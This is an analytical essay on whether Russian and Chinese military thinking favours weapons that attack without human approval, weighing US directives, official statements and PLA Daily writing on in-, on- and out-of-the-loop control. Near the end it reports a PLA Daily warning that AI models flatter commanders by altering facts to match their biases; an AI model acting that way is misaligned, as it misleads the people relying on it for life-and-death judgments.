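# Russian and Chinese military AI: do they favour weapons that act without human control at the tactical level?

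## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the American military's definition. Since then, small, cheap drones have gained cameras and software that can recognise a vehicle, and armies at war now jam the radio links people use to steer them.

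Western officials and analysts often say that Russia and China will go further than Western armies in using weapons that act without human control. They usually mean that Russian and Chinese military thinking accepts machines that choose and attack targets without human approval in local combat, while people remain in charge of the larger decisions. The claim comes largely from the United States. *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control*, in The National Interest, described a longstanding concern among Pentagon leaders that neither country would follow ethical rules like the American ones.

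### Several claims in one sentence

What is true of Russia's military need not be true of China's. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, found that Russia was stronger in automated and remotely controlled weapons than in machine learning, and that its reasons for wanting more of all three included falling troop numbers and a very long border. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, described the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, as worried about falling behind the United States. She could not say with high confidence whether the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. The kind of evidence also differs, because Russia is fighting a large drone war and China is not.

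Soldiers divide war into three levels, which *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names as strategic, operational and tactical. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a platoon ambushing a column. The operational level covers campaigns, such as the weeks of fighting for a city. The strategic level covers the direction of the whole war, including whether to start, widen or end it. The claim has two parts, that machines may decide at the tactical level and that people must decide at the strategic level, and an army could easily fit one but not the other.

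Most of the systems used at the upper levels are also different in kind. They are decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes actions to a commander, who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats these systems separately from weapons because the dangers differ. A commander may come to accept the software's proposals without thinking hard about them, whereas the main concern with a weapon of limited autonomy is whether it recognises its targets reliably. A Chinese contract for planning software is therefore not evidence that Chinese drones may fire without a human order.

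"Favour" is the most ambiguous word in the claim, because it can mean either prefer or accept. An army prefers weapons without human control if it would let them attack alone even when the radio works and an operator has time to answer. It accepts them if it would rather have an operator in control but lets the weapon continue when that isn't possible. A still weaker version of the claim appears in The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?*, which says that certain ethical constraints may not exist for Russian or Chinese developers. That concerns a missing prohibition, not what anyone wants. The difference between preferring and accepting matters because Russia and China are not the only countries where such weapons are accepted. Wood and colleagues report that Ukrainian firms regard software that finishes an attack after the link is lost as a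 critical answer to Russian jamming, so doing the same would hardly set Russia apart from Ukraine.

Last, a forecast that weapons will act without human control doesn't show that they do so now. Nadibaidze reports that many Russian military policymakers and analysts think weapons will take over more tasks and eventually replace humans on the battlefield. American planners also write this way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quoted unpublished targeting guidance from April 2026, according to which the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked for a response, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, because the guidance describes what future wars may require and the official was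 describing current systems. Russian and Chinese forecasts may differ from current practice in the same way.

Two countries, two levels (the tactical and everything above it), two attitudes and two dates make sixteen separate claims, and the popular version combines most of them.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets once activated, and no one approves its attacks or can stop them.

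American officials classify these weapons slightly differently, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that much of the international debate has borrowed their wording. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (human on the loop) as well as weapons without such supervision (human out of the loop). News that an army is building autonomous weapons in this sense therefore does not show whether a human could stop them.

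Automation and autonomy also differ, though writers in Russia and abroad often confuse them. In the definitions Nadibaidze uses, an automated system follows a prewritten script, which makes it fairly predictable. An autonomous system performs a task without detailed rules for every step, so it is less predictable. A drone that flies through a list of map points is automated, while one that finds its own way round an obstacle has some autonomy. Neither ability means that the drone chooses whom to attack, and much of what manufacturers advertise as autonomy is autonomy in flying.

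Translation adds to the confusion. Russian military authors use "automation", "robotization" and "intellectualization", sometimes with overlapping meanings. The PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" as early as 2011, which Kania translates as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". That definition leaves open what role a human plays. She also notes that Chinese authors write about "intelligentized" weapons more often than autonomous ones, stressing how intelligently the weapon finds and engages its target. An author who praises intelligentized weapons may therefore have no view on whether a human should approve the attack.

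For drones, the most important distinction is between target selection and terminal guidance. Target selection means identifying a particular target, or a particular group of targets, for attack. Terminal guidance is software that steers a munition through the last stretch to a target, which a person may already have chosen. If an operator has chosen the target, the Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, even if software controls the entire final approach. The operator can choose a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing "tanks" in general, or one model of tank, does not count. By this standard, someone who launches a drone with the instruction to hit any tank it finds has left target selection to the drone.

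### One munition, twenty minutes

In a hypothetical case, a crew launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. It has twenty minutes to search a fixed area of four square kilometres for tanks. In the sixth minute, its camera picks up something under some trees, and its software classifies the vehicle as a tank.

In the first version, which has a human in the loop, the munition sends an image to its operator and keeps circling. The operator looks at the image and approves or refuses the attack. If the operator doesn't answer, the munition doesn't attack and comes down unused after twenty minutes.

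In the second version, the munition sends the same image and attacks after ten seconds unless the operator stops it. The human is on the loop. How much control this gives the operator depends on the workload. An operator with one munition can study the picture, but an operator with twelve munitions that all report at once has less than a second for each, so the right to stop an attack is close to a formality.

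In the third version, a jammer cuts the radio link before any image gets through. The munition is designed to attack alone when this happens, so the human is out of the loop. People still chose the area, the type of target and the time limit, and decided that a lost link should not end the mission. But nobody has looked at this vehicle, so nobody can notice if it is really an excavator.

All three versions could be the same aircraft with different settings. They differ in what the software does when no answer comes. If a jammer cuts the link, the first version does not attack unless its makers have built in a fallback. The second attacks when its countdown runs out, whether or not anyone planned for this, because an order to stop can no longer reach it. Wood and colleagues find both patterns in existing "last mile" systems. Some weapons make the final choice of target within narrow limits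 that people have set beforehand, and others become autonomous only when the connection fails.

A single flight can pass through all three categories:

| Minute | What happens | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The link works, and the operator must approve each attack | In the loop |
| 8 to 12 | Many vehicles appear, and the operator switches to the ten-second countdown | On the loop |
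| 12 to 17 | A jammer cuts the link, and the munition may attack alone | Out of the loop |
| 17 to 20 | The link returns, and the munition again asks for approval | In the loop |

So the categories describe a particular attack better than they describe a model of drone. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, could do more by itself than its users let it do. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which Just Security reads as a human in the loop.

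Another version differs in one detail. The operator approves the attack in the sixth minute, the jammer cuts the link during the dive, and terminal guidance keeps the munition on the tank for the last three hundred metres. The human was in the loop because the operator approved that particular attack, even though the munition guided itself at the end. The burnt-out tank would look the same as in the third version.

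Sometimes it is unclear what the person has approved. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm (several uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own operator) against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, this arguably breaks the link to the commander's original judgment, and it is uncertain who would answer for an unlawful strike. Limits on time and place only partly help. The Department of Defense requires weapons to finish within the time and area their commanders intended, or else to break off or request approval again, but a tank inside the right area may still be a different tank. If approval has to concern the particular attack, as in the definition above, a swarm that starts a new search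 no longer has a human in the loop, though it has one on the loop if somebody can still call it off.

### What outsiders can see

Public evidence about Russian and Chinese practice comes in five kinds, which do not all deserve the same weight:

- Official doctrine is approved guidance on how forces fight.
- Writing by officers and scholars, much of it in military journals, shows what the profession is debating.
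- Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about how it will behave, for instance at the United Nations.
- Procurement and research records, such as tenders, contracts and patents, show what an army is trying to obtain.
- Observed use, known from wreckage, video and intelligence reports, shows what weapons have done in combat.

The best evidence of a preference for weapons that act without human control would be a manual telling crews to let a munition attack on its own even when their link to it works. A drone that attacks on its own only when jammed is evidence that the military accepts such attacks. A rule that a person must approve every attack would be strong evidence against both preference and acceptance, if units obeyed it.

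Researchers lack manuals of this kind because the two armies do not publish most of their operational doctrine. Kania found in 2020 that China's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had released no policy or strategy formally setting out its plans for AI, and she knew of no Chinese counterpart to the American directive. She thought it very likely that Chinese capabilities went well beyond what open sources could show. Nadibaidze relied on media reports, press releases, speeches, think-tank studies and journal articles. China or Russia could require human approval under an unpublished rule, so the lack of a known requirement is weak evidence that none exists.

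Whether a weapon acts without human control depends on its software settings and the unit's orders, so observing it in use does not get round the secrecy. Kania remarks that nobody can readily tell from a system's appearance how far it is autonomous and how far someone controls it remotely. The best-known dispute involves a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, rather than a Russian or Chinese weapon. In 2021 a United Nations panel suggested that it had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator, and media around the world reported the first use of a "killer robot". The manufacturer disputed that the weapon was fully autonomous. In 2022 Nadibaidze still found it unclear whether the munition had been in an autonomous mode at the time.

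## American statements about Russia and China, and the American rule

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a weapon is set to act without human control, so much of the public case against Russia and China rests on statements by American officials. These officials read secret intelligence, so their statements deserve some weight even when they cite no evidence. But several of them claimed less than later accounts suggest.

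### Esper's speech and its retelling

Defense Secretary Mark Esper said on 9 September 2020, in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, that Moscow had announced autonomous systems using AI on land, in the air, in nuclear submarines and in military command. He expected Russia to use them in future combat zones. He also said that Chinese arms manufacturers were selling autonomous drones "they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes", and that the PLA hoped to use cheap, long-range autonomous vehicles against American forces.

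Esper relied on Moscow's announcements for his statements about Russia and on manufacturers' claims for those about Chinese drones. Neither source shows who approves an attack. A drone also conducts a lethal targeted strike when its operator picks the target and the drone guides itself there. Esper's sentence about future combat zones was a forecast, and he did not say in the speech that either country rejected human control of weapons.

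He drew a moral contrast based mostly on surveillance. He described how Beijing used cameras and data against Uighurs and against protesters in Hong Kong, "unencumbered by privacy laws or ethical governing principles". On the role of AI in killing, he spoke only of the American side, where its job was "to support human decision-makers, not replace them". A listener could easily conclude that Chinese and Russian AI did replace them, but that is a guess. Surveillance is poor evidence for it, because a government that wants to watch everyone may also want to supervise its weapons closely.

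Kris Osborn, then defense editor of The National Interest, made the guess explicit. His account of the speech opens with Pentagon concern that Russia and China might remove humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. He attributed this concern to unnamed "Pentagon leaders". It isn't in the speech, though he may well have heard it from them.

He did something similar with a remark by Nand Mulchandani, then acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Mulchandani told reporters that China and Russia were developing and exporting autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards and policies". This was a fair complaint about existing products whose sellers had not shown their safeguards. The opening sentence of The National Interest's version describes Russia and China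 as "not paying attention to ethical limits or considerations", which is a claim about their attitudes rather than about missing evidence.

### Later statements

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, warned in 2021 that China may not be bound by the same testing and ethical code as the United States. The commission was describing a possible difference in procedures for planners to consider. Poorly tested weapons will hit the wrong targets more often, whether or not a person approves each attack.

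Osborn (2024) quotes from *The Operational Environment 2024-2034*, a report by the intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command. According to the report, China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, especially at the lower levels, so they want to take decisions away from individual soldiers as far as possible and rely on "machine-driven guidance" instead. The US Army, by contrast, relies on its soldiers' intuition and improvisation and often delegates decisions to lower levels, which is why it cultivates a strong corps of sergeants.

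The Army's statement comes closest to the popular claim, since it concerns intentions and the lower ranks. But the guidance it describes is what a decision-support system provides. A lieutenant who receives a target from headquarters software and orders his men to fire has much less discretion, but he has still approved the attack. Decisions taken away from junior soldiers could also go to senior officers rather than to the weapon. The passages that Osborn quotes cite no Chinese order, manual or weapon as evidence of the motive. The warning about "100-percent computer-driven lethal force" in the same article is Osborn's own.

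In June 2026, President Donald Trump wrote in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that America's competitors had continued to develop and deploy AI and autonomous technologies, "employing them with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Esper had made a forecast and the commission had given a warning, but Trump claimed that competitors were already doing this. He named no country, weapon or incident. His sentence covers intelligence work as well as war, so domestic surveillance alone might be enough to make it true. The government may have secret evidence about weapons, but it published none with the memorandum.

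### What Directive 3000.09 requires

All three of Osborn's articles contrast Russia or China with an American policy that keeps a human in the loop whenever a weapon may kill. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that governs such weapons, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

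This rule covers design and does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. The crew in the earlier example exercised some judgment when they sent their munition to search for tanks, even if it then attacked on its own. Whether that is enough depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

The directive also sets out a detailed procedure for approving autonomous weapons, so it does not ban them. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The weapon must pass a second review before it reaches troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviews cover both new autonomous weapons and existing weapons modified to act autonomously. A weapon that has already passed must be reviewed again if its algorithms,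 missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review and go through the ordinary approval process. One is the semi-autonomous weapon, provided that it has no autonomous mode. Another is the supervised weapon that defends a base, a crewed vehicle or ship, or a deployed drone against objects such as incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt too. For the loitering munition from the earlier example and for a ship's gun, the results are as follows:

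| Weapon | Does a person approve each attack? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that can strike only a target its operator has picked | Yes | No |
| The same munition with a setting to attack alone when jammed | Not when jammed | Yes |
| The same munition with a ten-second countdown that its operator can stop | No | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | No | No |

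The American rule therefore allows a weapon to attack without anyone approving the particular attack, and the ship's gun doesn't need the senior review. The second and third weapons in the table could lawfully enter American service if the officials approved them.

The directive requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand what the system is doing. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human on the loop, but the principle does not specify that a person must be able to step in during every attack.

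It is hard to know how much the senior review has restrained anyone. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019. In 2023 the Pentagon expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to help developers through the process. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new version was clearer but added no major limits on autonomous weapons.

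### The rule in late 2026

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September. That same week *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves. No new version had appeared by early December, but the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that the old one still applies.

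Trump's order leaves the direction of the change open. He asked for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but neither endorsed nor dropped the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. He wanted AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. He also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public.

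The same memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which gave critics reason to expect a looser rule. A week later, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The provision would add little if the directive already guaranteed this. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called for a wider rule that would treat the software that selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

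The Pentagon's thinking about future weapons has changed faster than the directive. Its unpublished targeting guidance of April 2026, described in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, presents a human in the loop as current practice. It describes a future change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop), and possibly to complete autonomy later. The guidance also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". Asked about the guidance, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This statement describes practice and does not specify which decisions are critical.

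Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes the command's job as building and providing autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operating capability. The mission statement it quotes is about producing affordable uncrewed systems in quantity and doesn't cover who approves an attack. If the PLA had founded a command with this name, some Western readers would probably have taken it as proof of the popular claim.

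### From a missing rule to a preference

The popular argument is roughly that the United States has a rule that keeps a human in control of every attack, that Russia and China have no such rule, and that they therefore prefer weapons without human control.

The first premise is false, for the reasons above. American policy gives senior officials control over which autonomous weapons the military develops and fields, and requires testing. A country without such a policy might still exercise about as much human control at the moment of attack as the United States does.

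The second premise is uncertain, because both armies keep much of their guidance secret.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. The United States had no such directive until November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Few people would infer that the Pentagon preferred weapons without human control in 2011. An army with no written rule may still keep people in charge out of habit, because it distrusts the software, or because its commanders prefer to make decisions themselves.

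Without a rule requiring senior review, a country is somewhat more likely to accept weapons that attack without human control. There is less assurance that anyone has questioned a weapon closely before it reaches the troops, and there are fewer obstacles for a commander who wants to let it attack alone. This is close to what Mulchandani and the commission said. Showing that Russia or China prefers such weapons would require evidence from the countries themselves, such as the Chinese articles that CNA, an American research organisation, has surveyed.

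### Preparing for an opponent who accepts more risk

American officials can answer that a planner doesn't need to know what the PLA prefers. Suppose a unit defends itself by jamming, on the assumption that enemy drones need a radio link so that an operator can approve each attack. If the drones don't need the link, jamming won't stop them and people die. Preparing for such drones wastes some money if they never appear, but that is a much smaller loss. Preparing can therefore make sense even if the planner puts the chance of meeting them at one in ten.

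I think we should accept this argument as far as it goes.

 

It justifies defences well. The Army report advises soldiers in every type of unit to become as familiar with anti-drone equipment as with their own weapons, which is sensible whether a person or a machine picks the drones' targets. The directive already allows for fast defences by exempting supervised systems that shoot down incoming munitions from the senior review.

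The case for building American attack weapons of the same kind also assumes that removing the human wins battles. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, disputes this for ground combat. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He grants that software might have flagged the contradictions in his information, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that a machine cannot judge whether a child crouching by the road in a city is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. If he is right, an opponent who takes humans out of street fighting accepts more risk and may gain little. Ramos also describes a "growing desire" to remove humans from lethal decisions, which he does not limit to Russia or China.

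Warnings about rivals also help to justify American programmes. Esper said that the United States must not cede the high ground, and in the same speech he announced plans to request more money for AI training. Trump's sentence about competitors comes between a complaint about bureaucracy and a promise to accelerate. The April guidance cites adversaries' progress as a reason why American forces may need complete autonomy. An official who wants money for drones can still be right about the PLA, but repeating a warning without publishing new evidence adds little support for it. A Chinese planner could likewise cite the April guidance to ask for completely autonomous weapons.

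## What Chinese military writers say about human control

American officials have published little evidence of what the PLA wants, but Chinese officers and defence scholars have written thousands of commentaries, reports and journal articles, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some of these writers call for software that picks targets and permits attacks in local combat, which is roughly what Western officials fear. Others insist that a commander must make the final decision. The same army newspaper has published both kinds of article.

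### Intelligentized warfare and its official standing

The PLA calls the kind of war it is preparing to fight intelligentized warfare. According to Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, three authors at the PLA's National Defense University defined this in 2018 as war that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Chinese planners see it as the last of three stages. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) wrote for the American research organisation RAND, explains that mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization means connecting them and turning what they detect into digital data. Intelligentization adds AI, partly because the weapons produce so much data and partly to automate the weapons themselves, so that decisions come faster.

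The Chinese government uses the term officially. In its 2015 defence white paper, it planned for informatized local wars, and in the 2019 edition it added that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon". At the Party congress of October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces and used the word "intelligentization" three times, by the count in Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The navy's newspaper ran a series to explain these ideas to naval personnel. One contributor was Zhang Long, whose *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers both the uses and the limits of AI.

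Neither the white paper's forecast nor Xi's instruction on what to build specifies who approves an attack. CSET found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that the definitions remained "purposefully vague". Officers disagree on whether it is a new kind of war. Li Minghai of the National Defense University treats it as the product of a new age, as mechanized war was the product of the industrial age. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized warfare.

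Foreign analysts have no doctrine to read, so they read PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which typically prints four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. These articles presumably stay within the range of acceptable opinion, but they aren't orders. Foreign accounts sometimes misrepresent their status. The Washington Times (2026) presented an article on air warfare by the military author Chai Shan as an "internal Chinese military report", although PLA Daily had published it the previous September. The US Air Force think tank that translated it said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". If that is true of PLA Daily articles in general, orthodoxy on human control must be fairly broad, because the articles contradict one another.

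### Permission to attack

The Chinese text closest to the popular claim appeared in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019. Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the PLA's Academy of Military Science divided command into tactics, campaigns and strategy, and gave AI a different amount of authority at each level. In Iida's summary, their proposal looks like this:

| Level | Authority for AI | Authority for humans |
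|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Command in actions such as air, missile and network defence | Direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex surroundings |
| Campaigns | Part of the authority over planning, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources | The remainder |
| Strategy | None, though AI may assist | Personnel, when to start and end combat, and weapons that can cause mass casualties |

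Yuan and his colleagues treated selecting targets and authorising attacks as part of tactical command. They argued that AI reacts far faster than people, that the transfer of this authority to AI was already accelerating, and that armies should avoid failures caused by slow human reactions. They wanted humans to keep the final decision at the strategic level, even if AI improved rapidly.

Yuan and his colleagues, who work at the PLA's own think tank, recommend machine control at the tactical level. But their examples are all defensive and do not include hunting for tanks. A system that shoots down missiles has seconds to act, and the American directive exempts such systems from its senior review when an operator supervises them. Yuan and his colleagues go further than the directive, because they want the software to hold command authority, although this could still leave room for an operator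 to watch the software and stop it.

The exceptions could also apply widely. An attack on a foreign warship near Taiwan would be politically sensitive by almost any standard, and a city full of civilians would presumably count as complex surroundings. How much authority the machine kept would depend on who applied the exceptions and how strictly. The article's title, which Iida translates as *Also Discuss "Autonomous Decision Making" by Intelligentized Command*, suggests that the article contributed to an existing debate.

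### CNA's survey of 52 articles

To find out how common such views were, Pollpeter and Kerrigan of CNA (2021) collected and coded 52 articles by Chinese authors, published between October 2017 and December 2020. Their study, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, has a chapter on how humans and machines would divide the work.

Most of the writers surveyed kept humans in command, especially at the strategic level, but with only limited control over machines at the tactical level. This finding is the closest to the popular claim, and it draws on many writers rather than a single article. But "limited control" is vague. It could mean that a human on the loop supervises the weapon and can intervene, or that a crew sets limits in advance and then lets the munition operate on its own. The finding therefore doesn't establish whether anyone could still call off an attack.

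A minority expected machines to replace humans, but they did not necessarily want this. An officer may predict a development he would like to prevent or one he thinks the enemy will force on him. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cautioned that no official consensus existed.

The majority and minority also overlap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's footnotes cite some of the same articles for both, including work by Li Minghai and Chai Shan. In a January 2019 article, which Iida summarises, Li wrote that humans and machines would share decision-making, with humans taking the high-level decisions that need a certain artistry and machines doing the computation. He also expected that, if neural networks advanced far enough, AI might one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement. A reader could place him in either group, depending on whether the question was about the next war or a distant one. His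 prediction about strategic decisions also conflicts with the popular claim, because it extends the machine's role beyond tactics.

The other writers Iida cites hold similarly varied views. Xu Chunlei and two colleagues imagined a "command brain" in which human and machine would merge. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces thought that people would remain the decisive factor because machines were products of human wisdom. Iida also describes a common expectation that unmanned systems will do most of the fighting while people withdraw from the front line to direct campaigns and strategy from the rear. Such a withdrawal does not necessarily remove human control, since a drone operator far from the battle may still approve every attack.

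The survey is small compared with the literature. It covers 52 articles over 39 months, or about 16 a year, whereas Takagi found 132 articles touching on military AI in PLA Daily alone in 2023. It also ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, which gave Chinese authors new things to write about.

### PLA Daily in 2023

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all the articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 of them, so that he could not pick only those that suited an argument. Among the 132 that discussed AI, he counted 40 on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing how people think and 10 on tracking the battlefield.

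Many of the Chinese military writers worried that unmanned weapons might escape control and act against their operators' intentions, and that biased training data might cause malfunctions. They feared that such weapons would make an unintended first strike more likely, or that fighting would move faster than political leaders could decide, so that a crisis escalated without anyone choosing it. One writer warned against removing a weapon completely from human control. Some argued that AI has no ethics or empathy and doesn't understand the laws of war, so a system might get out of control and kill innocent people indiscriminately. They proposed keeping a human in the loop.

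These articles suggest that at least some Chinese military thinkers pay attention to ethical limits. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers, and he found the warnings similar to American ones. But he doesn't count the warnings as he does the uses of AI, so we can't tell how many authors asked for a human in the loop. A warning in a newspaper also doesn't oblige the engineers who write a drone's software to act on it.

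Other writers in the same year expected machines to take over much more. Some described three phases. In the first, a commander asks a language model about similar wars in the past. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans or the whole operation from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. As evidence that this was possible, they cited AI's high scores in American examinations, and they suggested that it might eventually surpass most commanders.

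They also drew an argument from the game of Go. AlphaGo, a program that learned partly from human play, beat human champions. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and then beat AlphaGo. If war works the same way, they argued, an army whose AI learns without human experience will defeat all others, and eventually only another AI will be able to stop it. An officer who believes this has a reason to remove people from decisions even if he would rather keep them, because a human check would slow his side down and the enemy might not have one. An important weakness in the comparison is that Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas other PLA Daily writers complained that battlefield data is incomplete, unlabelled and full of enemy deception.

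Some writers answered the list of dangers with an analogy. London had 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century, and their manure was a serious problem until motor cars replaced them. The writers suggested that new forms of war might make today's problems irrelevant in the same way. This is a reason not to let known risks stop development, and it is probably the most worrying argument in Takagi's study, because no particular risk could count against it. The writers wanted China to design the next form of war before its rivals did, but they did not say who would give the order to fire, so their argument is not a case for attacks without human approval.

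### "Humans plan and AI executes"

*The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), a CNA newsletter, described two further PLA Daily articles on human control. The title of one called "human-on-the-loop" the trend for intelligentized command systems, and its author argued that technology would drive armies towards this arrangement. This prediction concerns command systems rather than weapons. Headquarters software could issue orders unless the commander stopped it, which could matter more than the settings of a single munition because one order can send many weapons. In the other article, a researcher at the Naval Research Academy argued that people would remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology through planning to execution.

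The third article, published on 31 December 2024, favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star. Commanders would develop the strategy and tactics, and the technology would carry them out with some human oversight.

The formula alone would permit even the jammed munition's attack in the earlier example. The crew planned the search and AI executed it, although nobody approved the attack on that vehicle. A human on the loop would be enough to fulfil the promise of some oversight.

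The rest of the article is much stricter. It says machines should analyse data and suggest actions, while "final decisions rest with human commanders", partly because nobody can see inside an AI system well enough to catch its errors. The article also notes that a machine cannot take responsibility for its decisions. It cites missile defence, where even advanced autonomous systems typically rely on human operators for the final decision.

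Yuan and his colleagues wanted to give AI command authority over missile defence, among other tasks. PLA Daily published that recommendation and, within six years, another article that used missile defence to show why people should keep the final say. If people should decide even in missile defence, where time is shortest, it is hard to see why a machine should decide alone in a slower engagement. The later article therefore seems to support limiting tactical autonomy, although its slogan, quoted alone, would allow quite a lot of it.

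The difference might mean that opinion had moved towards caution, or only that the two articles had different authors. The Star attributed the article's preference to the PLA, which gives it more authority than a newspaper article normally has. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove every risk, as a later piece in PLA Daily shows. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports its warning that AI models tend to alter facts to suit their users' biases and may even endorse blatant errors. If a commander asks such a model whether a shape under the trees is a tank, it may give the answer he hopes for, and his approval would then do little to prevent a mistake.

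### Performing better and acting alone

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng offer a longer timetable. They divide the development of AI in war into three phases, with small swarms moving increasingly outside the human loop around the 2050s. This supports the popular claim's focus on the tactical level, since a small swarm is a tactical force. But the change is roughly a quarter of a century away, so the timetable is poor evidence about weapons in service now. A forecast also would not stop the PLA from using the technology if it arrived earlier.

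In 2026 the China analyst Sunny Cheung wrote that Chinese authors increasingly agreed about how well machines perform in concrete tactical missions. This does not mean they agree that machines should carry out those missions unsupervised.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over a hundred excavators. The software mistakes five for tanks, and an operator who looks at the same images without help mistakes ten. If their mistakes are independent, only about one excavator in two hundred will be mistaken for a tank by both, so a weapon that attacks only when both identify a tank will hit far fewer excavators than one that relies on either alone. An officer could therefore accept every favourable claim about the software and still want an operator to confirm its choice.

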